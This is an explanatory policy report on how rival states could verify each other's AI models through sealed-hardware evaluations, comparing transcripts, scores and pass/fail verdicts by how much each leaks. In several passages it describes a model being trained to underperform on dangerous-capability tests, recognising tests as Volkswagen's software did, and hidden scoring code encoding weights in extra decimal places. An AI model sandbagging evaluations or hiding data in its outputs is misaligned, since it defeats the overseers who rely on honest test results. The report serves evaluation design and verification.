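# How Much to Reveal: Result Formats for AI Evaluations Between Rival States

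## The testing problem between rival states

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. The tester writes a set of questions or tasks, gives them to the model and marks the answers. Developers evaluate their own models, and outside groups and government bodies such as Singapore's AI Safety Institute also run evaluations. Some evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks or guide someone through making a biological weapon.

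Testers and developers usually rely on a good deal of mutual trust, which rival states lack to a large extent. Suppose two governments agree that neither will field a model above a certain level of skill at cyberattack, and that each may check the other's models. The testing state will not want to reveal its questions, and the tested state will not want to hand over its model. One technical solution is to run the test inside sealed hardware that neither government can look into, and to release only the result. The two states then have to agree on whether the result will be a full record of the session, a mark for each question, a total score or a bare pass or fail. Each of these can reveal more than the testing state needs to know.

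A secret test of some dangerous skill might have 100 questions, each marked right or wrong. A model that gets fewer than 20 right counts as below the danger threshold and passes; otherwise it fails. Because a low score passes, a tested state that wants a pass has a reason to make its model look weaker than it is.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are the obvious pair for such a test, but their talks have not come close to arranging one. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to open a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they set up a formal dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical,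 except that the American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Both promised another exchange in or by November. Wu (2026) wrote in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

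US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the US-China AI dialogue should include an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

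Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged closer coordination against AI's safety risks and insisted that AI stay under human control. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how that will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither Xinhua's report nor Bessent's account mentions one state testing the other's models. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of an agreement to do so, or of a separate November session of the dialogue. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December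 at the G20 summit in Miami.

Swapping testing methods is a much smaller step than mutual testing, because a government can choose how much of its methods to describe. In mutual testing, each government exposes a real model to questions that a rival wrote, and the rival may act on the answers.

### Three secrets

The tested state's first concern is protecting its model. A model consists mainly of its weights, the large set of numbers that training produces, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Even companies on good terms with their testers guard their weights closely. In *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on a pilot that Google ran with several outside groups, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe weights as a massive capital investment and a possible dual-use capability, meaning one with both civilian and military applications. They know of no case in which a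 developer gave an outside evaluator an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights to keep the evaluator's questions private.

The testing state must protect its test items. In commercial testing, the usual fear is that questions will end up in a model's training data and raise its score. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and others that found strong evidence of this for about half of 31 models. In a test for dangerous skills, the tested state has an incentive to lower its model's score. If it obtained the 100 questions, it could train the model to get them wrong while leaving the underlying skill intact. The items are also sensitive because a hard, realistic question about attacking a power grid reveals what its author knows about such attacks.

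A model's capability level may also be military intelligence in its own right. The former American officials Chow interviewed favoured the AI talks partly because the talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Test results can reveal more than talks can. A score on a cyberattack test can show the testing state whether its rival poses a threat or is behind. In remarks carried by AsiaOne, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that thinks this way would value a reliable measure of that lead, and its rival would have good reason to withhold it.

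Good engineering could in principle keep the weights and the questions secret forever, but not the capability level, because that is what the test measures. A result that revealed nothing about capability would be useless to the testing state, so the tested state must reveal something, and the two sides can bargain only over how much.

### Sealed hardware

Whoever runs a computer can normally see all the data on it, and can also run a different program from the one a customer asked for and send back false results. A secure enclave is hardware that runs agreed code on data its operator cannot read. Intel and AMD both sell processors with this feature. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in working memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. The key never leaves dedicated circuits that no software can read, so an operator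 who physically inspects the memory finds only encrypted data. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk.

Attestation lets each party detect a substituted program. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, the chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave loads its software, it computes a hash of each layer, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs the set of hashes. Before sending any data, each party requests this signed report and compares the hashes with those of the code it agreed to. Each party includes a random number of its own in the request, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. If the software is public and always builds to an identical copy, the party can compute the correct hashes itself.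 Trask and colleagues note that this system still requires trust. The computer's operator and the chip's manufacturer could defeat it by colluding, and the lowest layers of the chip's own software are closed, so everyone has to trust what the manufacturer says about them.

### What the output gives away

Even an enclave that works flawlessly hides only its inputs, and a recipient can still infer information from the output. Trask and colleagues explain the basic arrangement with the millionaires' problem, a classic cryptography puzzle that also shows this limit. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They start an enclave with a short public program, check the attestation, and each enter a balance. The program reports who has more, deletes everything and shuts down.

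Suppose Anna has $40 million and Ben has $65 million. The enclave reports that Ben is richer. Anna now knows that Ben has more than $40 million, and Ben knows that Anna has less than $65 million. They learned this without breaking the encryption, by combining the answer with what they already knew. Anna could have learned more by lying. The enclave cannot check what she enters, so if she had entered $60 million, it would still have reported that Ben is richer, and she would have learned that he has more than $60 million. Ben's only protection would be a different question, a less informative answer or a check on what Anna enters, since better hardware would not help.

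The same holds for the 100-question test. However good the enclave is, a pass tells the testing state that the model got between 0 and 19 questions right. Just as Anna can choose which number to enter, the testing state can choose its questions, and so decide what the result will be about. If it built all 100 questions around one unpublished software flaw, the result would suggest whether the rival's model could find that flaw. The tested state would have no way to object, because it never sees the questions. Arms inspectors have faced a related problem, since a measurement that confirms a nuclear warhead is genuine can also reveal its design.

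### The 2026 double-blind pilot

Google DeepMind announced on August 27, 2026 that it had run two sealed tests of this kind on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call this the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinates the two sides. In one test, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons maintains. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and they covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to draw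 out content that would be harmful in Singapore. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, one party starts the enclave, which gives it no privilege except the power to switch the enclave off. Both parties check the attestation. The model's owner uploads weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads prompts and the code that scores the answers. Each then reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve. When they submit the code, they also choose whether the result goes to both parties or only one.

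Reviewing the code is harder here than in the millionaires' problem, where both sides can read the whole program, because the developer's code and the evaluator's scoring method may both contain trade secrets. PySyft therefore lets each side black out passages, provided that the hidden code calls only functions from an approved list. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so a reviewer does not need to know what the hidden code computes.

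In the pilot this safeguard was incomplete. Gemini ran on proprietary components, and the team judged that replacing them with open ones would take too much engineering, so some of the code could not be inspected and was not on the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. AVERI also had to trust Google in two other ways. Outsiders could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because each build includes private signing keys, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI could reasonably accept these gaps in a first trial with a cooperative company, but a testing state could not, because it would be relying on the tested state to vouch for the machine. Replacing Google with a neutral host would solve only part of the problem. The pilot used an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip, both from American companies, and a Chinese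 ministry would have to believe that neither company would ever help the US government.

The accounts of the pilot also differ on what came out of the enclave. The diagram in *Double Blind Evals* shows aggregate metrics going to the evaluator before the enclave closes down. In the same paper's description of the AILuminate run, AVERI encrypted and decrypted both the prompts and the model's outputs, and its staff evaluated those outputs. An aggregate score would have shown AVERI how often the model misbehaved, but staff evaluating the outputs would have seen nearly a full transcript of what the model wrote. The announcements do not resolve this difference. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google could see neither prompts nor responses, and that the evaluators could not see the weights. It does not state how much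 of the responses the evaluators saw.

The choice between an aggregate score and a set of readable answers hardly mattered to Google, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was already on the market and anyone could question it. The pilot protected the weights and the prompts, but the model's capability level was never secret. Two rival states testing an unreleased military model would need to protect all three, and the choice of result format would be one of the main things they negotiated. The pilot is more encouraging on practical matters. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5 percent and identify legal agreements and code review as the bottleneck, though both would presumably take longer between hostile governments than between Google and a nonprofit.

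The form of the result matters more when nobody can inspect the code running in the enclave. Even with every network connection blocked, that code can hide information in the result, which everyone has approved for release. Hidden code in the testing state's scoring program could, for instance, report an average to twelve decimal places and encode fragments of the model's weights in the last few digits. A transcript of many pages could hold far more. If the tested state received a copy of the result, its code could leak the secret questions in the same way, because it handles them. This is one reason to send the result to only one party.

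In a footnote to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance, Baker and colleagues remark that an output of only pass or fail leaves little bandwidth for extracting secrets. This is plainly true of the model's weights and the test questions in any single test, because a verdict with two possible values carries at most one bit of information. The format protects the model's capability level less well, because the verdict itself reveals something about that level, and a state allowed to run a new test every month will receive a new verdict every month.

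## Four ways to report a result

Suppose the testing state's 100 questions all concern cyberattack, with 20 in each of five fields: finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them, moving through a network after a break-in, avoiding detection, and attacking the control systems of power stations and factories. The model answers every question inside the enclave and gets 14 right, 10 of them on attacking control systems. It passes because 14 is below the threshold of 20 correct answers.

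The two states could release this result in four ways. A full transcript records every question, everything the model wrote in reply (including any reasoning before the answer) and every action it took, such as running a program. Per-item scores give one mark for each question, without the text. An aggregate score is a single total, here a whole number from 0 to 100. A threshold verdict shows only whether the total is a pass (0 to 19) or a fail (20 to 100).

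| Format | What leaves the enclave | How to compute it from the format above |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 100 questions, 100 replies and a log of actions | |
| Per-item scores | 100 marks in question order, 14 right and 86 wrong | Mark each reply against the answer key |
| Aggregate score | 14 | Count the right answers |
| Threshold verdict | Pass | Compare the total with the cutoff |

The steps that turn one result format into the next are part of the test. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues count the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching replies to the key and the procedure for combining marks as part of a test's content. They recommend keeping the content, including any scoring thresholds, secret and publishing the design, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.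 Rival states could follow most of this advice, but the tested state is unlikely to accept a secret threshold.

Marking a transcript requires an answer key, which only the testing state has. A transcript without marks would therefore not tell the tested state which replies the testing state accepts as correct. For the tested state, a transcript is the finest-grained of the four formats only if it includes the marks.

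### Why a coarser result cannot reveal more

Anyone who can compute the coarser result from the finer one learns nothing new by also receiving the coarser one. Information theorists call the general rule the data-processing inequality. Let X be the secret, such as the model's skill in each field, Y the finer result and Z the coarser one. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If Z depends only on Y, and perhaps on some random numbers unrelated to X, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

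What Y and Z together reveal about X equals what Y reveals plus whatever Z adds for someone who already has Y. It also equals what Z reveals plus whatever Y adds for someone who already has Z. Z adds nothing for someone who has Y, while Y may add something for someone who has only Z, so Y must reveal at least as much as Z.

A coarser result distinguishes fewer cases. About 44 quadrillion different patterns of marks add up to 14, and someone who receives only the total cannot tell which one occurred. A pass covers 20 different totals, and a fail covers 81. *Observer-Quotient Security* (2026), a paper on measuring leaks from hidden states, states the rule that further processing never lets an observer draw a distinction that the finer signal did not allow.

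An average in bits can still miss what a government cares about. One bit on whether its model can shut down a power station may matter more than fifty bits about the model's writing style. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (Américo, Alvim and McIver, 2018) sets out a stronger result, the Coriaceous Theorem, that accounts for such differences. The paper describes a system as a table that gives the probability of each output for each possible secret, and an adversary by what it would gain from each action if a given secret were true. The adversary might need the exact secret, need only a close guess, have several guesses or be penalised for a wrong one. Whatever its goals and prior beliefs, processing the output further never raises its expected gain. Conversely, if no processing can turn output A into output B, some adversary would gain more from B than from A.

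Statisticians had reached the same ordering decades earlier by asking what a signal is worth to the person who receives it. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) called one experiment more informative than another if its user can do at least as well in every possible decision. He proved that this holds whenever the user can simulate the other experiment's outcome from the outcome of the first. For example, a testing state that knows the total can work out the verdict and act as it would have on the verdict alone, so the extra detail cannot leave it worse off. The converse is harder to prove, and Blackwell (1953) gave a general proof in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*. If only two truths are possible, such as dangerous or safe, comparing two signals requires only comparing their false passes and false fails.

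"Every possible decision" includes decisions the tested state would hate to help its rival make. A finer result helps the testing state judge whether the tested state is keeping the agreement, but it also helps the testing state decide, just as reliably, which of its own networks to defend or when to start a conflict. The tested state cannot provide extra detail that is useful only for checking compliance.

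Blackwell's theorem assumes that the same test takes place whichever format the parties choose. If the testing state insists on transcripts, the tested state may submit a weaker model or refuse to take part, and the testing state may learn less than it would have learned from a plain verdict.

The extra detail in a finer result can also be useless for a particular question. If all 100 questions were equally hard and the testing state wanted only the model's overall success rate, the total would be as useful as the full list of marks, because chance alone would determine which 14 the model got right. In the example, however, the list shows that the model got half of the control-system questions right but only four of the other 80, which the testing state could not learn from the total alone.

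### What a transcript exposes

A transcript reveals a great deal about the model to the testing state, which already knows the test because it wrote the questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list what a developer may want to hide from an outside evaluator, including the model's weights, its training data, the procedure the developer uses to draw answers from it, and the details of its safeguards, which could help someone bypass them. A transcript offers clues to the last two. The log of actions shows which tools the model used and how it recovered from mistakes, and the model's refusals show roughly where the safeguards begin.

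Evaluators may also want the probability that the model gave to each possible next word. Using these probabilities reduces random variation in test results, but Bucknall and colleagues note that an outsider can also use them to work out undisclosed facts about a model's internal structure. An agreement that provides for transcripts should therefore limit them to text and actions.

A rival could also use transcripts as training material. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs and so gains some of its abilities at a fraction of the usual cost. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. In September,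 Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot, as well as 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek.

Anthropic competes with these companies, supports export controls on AI chips and made the attributions itself. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI give a similar picture, without a count for each company, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six firms and report a total of billions of tokens (word fragments) over millions of exchanges since late 2024.

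The transcript of one test is tiny compared with a distillation campaign. If each question takes one exchange, the 100-question test produces 100 exchanges. The smallest campaign for which Anthropic's September report gives a figure, by Xiaomi, had over 400,000, which is more than 4,000 such tests would produce. Alibaba's had as many exchanges as 1.5 million tests. A single transcript would therefore help very little in training an imitation, and fear of distillation alone is a weak reason to withhold one.

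This reason is stronger if each question is a long task in which the model takes hundreds of steps, or if the tests recur. Anthropic also reports that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, though it does not say how many. Developers can get transcripts from third parties. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime trained on conversations it bought from intermediaries, who had recorded their customers' use of Claude. A ministry that received transcripts for verification could just as easily pass them to its own country's developers.

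The more immediate danger is that a correct answer in a test of dangerous skills shows how to do something dangerous. In the example, the transcript contains ten successful solutions to problems about attacking control systems. The testing state may know only what counts as success, such as reading a password stored on a target machine. The transcript would show it a method that its own experts may have missed, and it could use that method at once, without training a model.

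Cutting or summarising the model's reasoning would make a transcript less revealing. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its internal reasoning so that stolen transcripts are less useful as training data. Two states could have the enclave do the same before it releases anything, but the testing state writes the questions and can ask for the reasoning as part of the answer. According to Anthropic's February report, DeepSeek did something similar by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished reply and write it out step by step. The enclave would therefore have to shorten the answers as well as the reasoning.

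If the transcript goes to the tested state instead, it exposes the questions, which that state could use to fake a low score. Even knowing the general form of a test can be enough to defeat it. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars recognised the official test from signs such as steering wheel position and engine running time, then changed how the emission controls worked. Similarly, a government that had read 100 questions could train its model to recognise others in the same style. Removing the questions from the transcript would not help much, because replies usually repeat enough of a question for a reader to reconstruct it.

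### What scores and verdicts expose

The testing state knows what each question covers, so it can use per-item scores to identify the model's strengths. It can see the cluster of ten right answers on control systems and find the hardest question the model solved. It can also compare two models question by question, which detects a difference between them more reliably than comparing totals.

The same list means little to a recipient who does not know the questions. If the enclave shuffles the 100 marks at random before releasing them, anyone who knows only the total could produce an equally good list by placing 14 ticks at random in 100 places. By Blackwell's criterion, the shuffled list is therefore exactly as informative as the number 14. Without shuffling, the cluster near the end would suggest that the questions come in groups, and a tested state that saw the list after every test could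 find out which marks changed when it altered its model.

An aggregate score reveals a model's overall level but not the pattern of results behind it. Scores of 3 and 14 both pass, but a 14 suggests to the testing state that its rival is closer to the limit. The tested state already has a fair idea of its own model's ability, so it mainly learns from the score how hard the test is. A threshold verdict removes most of this information because it reports only whether the model is over the limit, so the testing state can't distinguish a 3 from a 14 or a 19.

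If a program can mark the answers, the enclave can release a score or verdict and nothing else. Automated marking is easy when every question has one correct answer and much harder when the model must write a plan that an expert then judges. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes tamper-proof chips that report how their owners use them, and the same condition applies there. In the paper's example, records of how much computation each of three devices contributed are added up, and the total is reduced to a statement that it is below an agreed limit. Only that statement needs to leave the hardware, provided the hardware can do the whole calculation itself. Otherwise, a person has to see the detailed records. In an AI evaluation, that means somebody reads the transcript, even if the two governments have agreed to exchange only a verdict.

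As a compromise for such cases, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a representative of the verifying side read the records in a controlled room, under the owner's supervision, and take away only what they can remember. For transcripts, this would rule out distillation, because nobody can memorise a training set, but an expert could still remember a clever method of attack. Petrie and colleagues add that an AI agent might one day read the records instead and pass on only its conclusion.

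### Formats in between

The states could also agree to report domain sub-scores, which fall between two of the four formats. These are separate totals for each field, in this case 1, 2, 1, 0 and 10. They reveal more than the aggregate, which is their sum, and less than per-item scores, at least to the testing state. To the tested state, they can reveal more than per-item scores. If the states follow Truong and colleagues and publish the test's design, the tested state knows what the five fields are. It can then see from the sub-scores where its model did well, which it could not see from a shuffled list of all 100 marks.

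Rounded bands replace the exact total with a range, and it matters where the edges fall. If the enclave rounds every total to the nearest ten, 17 and 23 both become 20, although a model with 17 passes and one with 23 fails. Rounding allows eleven possible results and the verdict only two, so the rounded total will usually carry more bits, but it is worse for deciding whether the model is below the limit. A count of bits can thus rank two signals even when each is better for some decision, which is why *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019), a paper on measuring shared information, describes Blackwell's theorem as in some sense stronger than the data-processing inequality. If the bands have an edge at the cutoff, such as 0 to 9, 10 to 19 and 20 to 29, the testing state can always work out the verdict.

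A three-way verdict adds "inconclusive" for totals close to the cutoff. The states might agree on a pass for 0 to 14, inconclusive for 15 to 24 and a fail for 25 or more. This verdict and an ordinary one with a cutoff of 20 cannot be worked out from each other, because "inconclusive" does not show whether the total was below 20, and an ordinary pass does not show whether it was below 15. The three-way verdict avoids a dispute over one lucky guess, but it reveals most in the borderline cases it was meant for. A pass leaves 15 possible totals and a fail leaves 76, while "inconclusive" leaves only ten, all near the cutoff. The agreement would also need a rule for what happens after an inconclusive result, since repeating the test would release a second result.

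### Different results for each side

Besides sending the result to one side or to both, as in the double-blind pilot, the two states could agree on asymmetric release, in which each side receives a different format. The argument for this is that the same document reveals different secrets depending on who receives it. A transcript exposes the model to the testing state and the questions to the tested state.

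In one plausible arrangement, the testing state gets the aggregate score and the tested state gets only the verdict. The testing state can then see how close its rival is to the limit, and the tested state learns whether it passed but little about how difficult the questions were. A more cautious tested state would insist that both sides get only the verdict. It would probably not agree to receive nothing, because its rival could then claim that the model had failed, and it would have no result to counter the claim.

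Asymmetric release works only while no one has both results. Either side may publish its result to win an argument, or a spy may steal it. If one result can be computed from the other, as a verdict can from an aggregate score, someone who obtains both learns only what the finer one reveals. Otherwise, the two together can reveal more than either does alone. For example, if one side has the ordinary verdict and the other has the three-way version, anyone who sees both can place the total in one of four ranges: 0 to 14, 15 to 19, 20 to 24, or 25 and above. Negotiators assessing an asymmetric arrangement should therefore assume that someone might obtain both results.

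### A verdict with a reason

Suppose a later model gets 34 questions right and fails. The tested state will want to know why, and the testing state may want to add a short reason to the verdict. How much that reason reveals depends on which records someone needs to write it. "Fail, with 34 right" gives the aggregate score. "Fail, with most right answers on control systems" requires the totals for each field. "Fail, because the model combined two flaws in a substation's software to cut the power" discloses part of the transcript, including a method of attack and the content of a question.

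A fixed menu of reasons limits what a reason can reveal. The enclave might have six possible outputs, a pass and five fails, with each fail naming the field in which the model got the most right answers, under an agreed rule for ties. This format is finer than a plain verdict, because anyone can recover the verdict by ignoring the field. It can't be ranked against the aggregate score, because nobody can work out the field from a score of 34 or the score from the field. Free text has no such limit, because the person or program writing the reason can include any detail from the session.

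It is also hard to decide who should be told why a model failed. The tested state has the better claim to know, since it must change the model. But if it learns that control systems caused the failure, it also learns which subject to make the model underperform on next time.

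## How many bits one result reveals

Counting bits shows how much more one format reveals than another, which a ranking from finest to coarsest does not. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Ten such answers identify one possibility among 1,024, and each further bit doubles that number.

The number of bits a result reveals depends on the definition of a leak. Researchers in quantitative information flow, the branch of computer security that measures leaks, mostly use two definitions. One is based on the average uncertainty about a secret, and the other on the chance of guessing it.

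### Uncertainty and guesswork

The older definition comes from Claude Shannon's information theory. The entropy of a secret X, H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)), is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify it. If the testing state thinks the model will get between 8 and 15 test questions right, and considers all eight totals equally likely, the entropy of the total is 3 bits.

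The mutual information from the previous section is I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average entropy left after someone sees the result Y. In this case, the exact total removes all 3 bits of entropy. A result that only separates 8 to 11 from 12 to 15 removes 1 bit. A threshold verdict removes none, because the testing state was already sure of a pass.

A program that leaks little information on average can still sometimes reveal an entire secret, as Smith shows with two small programs in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*. In a version of the example that uses an 80-bit encryption key, with every value equally likely, the first program publishes the whole key if it is a multiple of eight, and otherwise publishes only the number 1. The second always publishes the last 11 bits of the key. Mutual information, which measures the average leak, is about 10.2 bits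 for the first program and 11 for the second, so the first looks slightly safer. But the first program reveals the entire key one time in eight, while someone who sees the second program's output has only one chance in 590 quintillion of guessing the rest.

Smith therefore proposed measuring the adversary's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Before the release, the best guess is the most likely value, which is correct with probability V(X) = max p(x). After the release, the best guess is the most likely value given the output, and its chance of being correct, averaged over outputs, is V(X|Y). Min-entropy leakage is log₂(V(X|Y) / V(X)), so a result that doubles the chance of a correct guess leaks one bit. By this measure, the program that sometimes publishes the whole key leaks 77 bits, and the other still leaks 11. This measure suits secrets such as keys and passwords, where one correct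 guess does the damage.

### Counting the possible outputs

A format with m possible outputs leaks at most log₂ m bits by either definition. For mutual information, this is because I(X; Y) also equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), and H(Y|X) is never negative. The leak therefore cannot exceed H(Y), the entropy of the output. H(Y) is greatest when all m outputs are equally likely, when it equals log₂ m.

An adversary trying to guess X can prepare one guess in advance for each of the m possible outputs. Each guess is right with probability at most V(X), so the adversary's chance of guessing correctly after seeing the output is at most m × V(X). The release therefore multiplies its chance of success by at most m, which is a leak of at most log₂ m bits.

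The most that a format can leak in one release, whatever the secret and however the parties behave, is its capacity. When the secret alone fixes the output, with no randomness, Smith shows that the capacity is exactly log₂ m, because for some prior beliefs all m outputs are equally likely. For the 100-question test, the capacities are:

| Format | Possible outputs | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
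| Full transcript (replies only) | about 2^1,700,000 | about 1.7 million |
| Per-item scores | 2^100 | 100 |
| Five domain scores, each from 0 to 20 | 21^5, or 4,084,101 | 22 |
| Aggregate score | 101 | 6.66 |
| Total rounded to the nearest ten | 11 | 3.46 |
| Pass, or fail with one of five fields named | 6 | 2.58 |
| Pass, inconclusive or fail | 3 | 1.58 |
| Threshold verdict | 2 | 1 |

The figure for transcripts assumes 100 replies of 1,000 tokens each, from a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens. Since 131,000 is roughly 2^17, each token carries up to 17 bits. The figure is a loose upper bound, because sensible text is far more predictable than random tokens. Longer replies or a log of the model's actions would raise it.

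Dropping the text reduces capacity by far the most. Reporting per-item scores instead of a transcript cuts capacity by a factor of 17,000. Reporting only the total cuts it by another factor of 15, and reporting only a verdict cuts it by a further factor of less than seven. Two states that have already agreed to withhold transcripts are therefore bargaining over little remaining capacity, at least as far as leaking the weights is concerned. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 800 billion bits. Sending that much would take some 470,000 tests even if every transcript were filled to capacity, and about 120 billion tests if only totals were reported.

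Publishing the total leaks information in the same way as publishing an election tally, an example Smith uses. If each of k voters is equally likely to choose either of two candidates, one candidate's tally leaks log₂(k + 1) bits about the individual ballots. With 100 voters, the tally makes an adversary 101 times more likely to guess every ballot correctly, but the chance is still only about 1 in 10^28. Real models are more predictable than Smith's voters because they tend to solve easy questions more often than hard ones. A testing state that learned only the total of 14 could therefore beat the odds calculated this way by guessing that the model had solved 14 easy questions.

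When a format involves chance, counting its possible outputs can greatly overstate the leak. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) gives the general formula for min-entropy capacity, log₂ Σ max p(y|x). The sum runs over every output y, and each term is the highest probability that any secret x gives that output. The shuffled list of marks from the previous section has 2^100 possible versions, so counting outputs would give a capacity of 100 bits. But if a model has k right answers, shuffling makes every list with k ticks equally likely, so the probabilities for those lists add up to 1. Since k can be anything from 0 to 100, the whole sum is 101, and the capacity is log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits, the same as for reporting only the total.

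Capacity is the safe measure because it already allows for a party trying to make the result carry some other secret. Mestel proved a version of the rule for systems in which both sides choose inputs. If such a system has no randomness, its capacity is the logarithm of the largest number of different outputs the observing side could see once it has fixed its own input. For a verdict, that number is at most two, whatever questions the testing state writes.

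The ceiling also applies to all the secrets combined, so a verdict cannot leak one bit about the weights and another bit about the model's skill to the same recipient. Mestel shows that the ceiling holds even for secrets that never entered the enclave but are related to something that did. For example, one model's score may reveal something about how good the tested state's next model will be, or how much computing power the state has, but no more than the format's capacity.

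### What a recipient expects to learn

Most results leak less than their capacity. Suppose the testing state is already 98 percent sure that the model will pass. The verdict then leaks an average of 0.98 × log₂(1/0.98) + 0.02 × log₂(1/0.02), or 0.14 bits. Min-entropy leakage is only 0.03 bits, because the verdict raises the testing state's chance of guessing the result correctly from 98 percent to 100.

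Heusser and Malacaria (2010) give an extreme case in *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities*. A program that checks one guess at a random 64-bit password leaks about 3.5 × 10^−18 bits on average, since the answer is almost certain to be no. But its capacity is one bit, because someone who had narrowed the password to two candidates would learn a full bit from the same check.

Expected leakage depends on the recipient's prior beliefs, which the tested state cannot reliably find out. It might accept a fine-grained format because it assumes its rival already knows roughly how good its models are. If the rival was only guessing, the result would reveal much more than the tested state expected. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues treat capacity as the robust choice when prior beliefs are unknown, because it takes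 the worst case over all of them.

Capacity limits only the average information over possible outcomes, so a single surprising result can reveal much more. If the testing state was 98 percent confident that the model would pass and it fails, the result reveals log₂(1/0.02), or 5.6 bits, even though the format has a capacity of one bit. The average stays below one bit because a pass is far more likely and reveals only 0.03 bits. A government worried about how much its rival would learn from a fail should consider that outcome separately from the average.

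### Decimal places

Each extra digit in a score multiplies the number of possible outputs by ten. In machine-learning contests, for example, the organisers keep the correct labels of a test set secret and score contestants' predictions against them.

Whitehill (2015), in *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, describes a contest with four yes-or-no items. The contestant gives the items probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 of being a yes. The organiser reports the AUC, which is the share of pairs of one true yes and one true no in which the contestant gave the yes the higher probability. Only one of the 16 possible sets of labels fits the reported score of 0.75, so the contestant now knows all four labels. The AUC had only eight possible outcomes here, including "undefined" when all the labels are the same, so this is also a case where a single result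 reveals 4 bits through a format with a capacity of 3. A perfect score of 1 would have revealed less, because three sets of labels fit it.

Log-loss, another common score, can reveal much more. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the contestant gave to each item's correct label, averaged over all items, so confident mistakes are penalized most. A count of right answers on 100 items has 101 possible values, but a log-loss can fall almost anywhere on a continuous scale. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proves that for a test set of any size, a contestant can choose predictions that give every possible combination of labels a different log-loss. The contestant can then work out every hidden label from one score, if it is reported with enough digits, without a trained model or any knowledge of the questions.

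The proof assumes unlimited precision, and rounding removes much of the danger. A score with d digits has about 10^d possible values, so it carries at most 3.32 bits per digit. A score needs at least 31 digits to reveal 100 yes-or-no labels in one release. The standard double-precision format is reliable to about 15 digits, enough for about 50 labels, and a two-digit score can reveal at most six.

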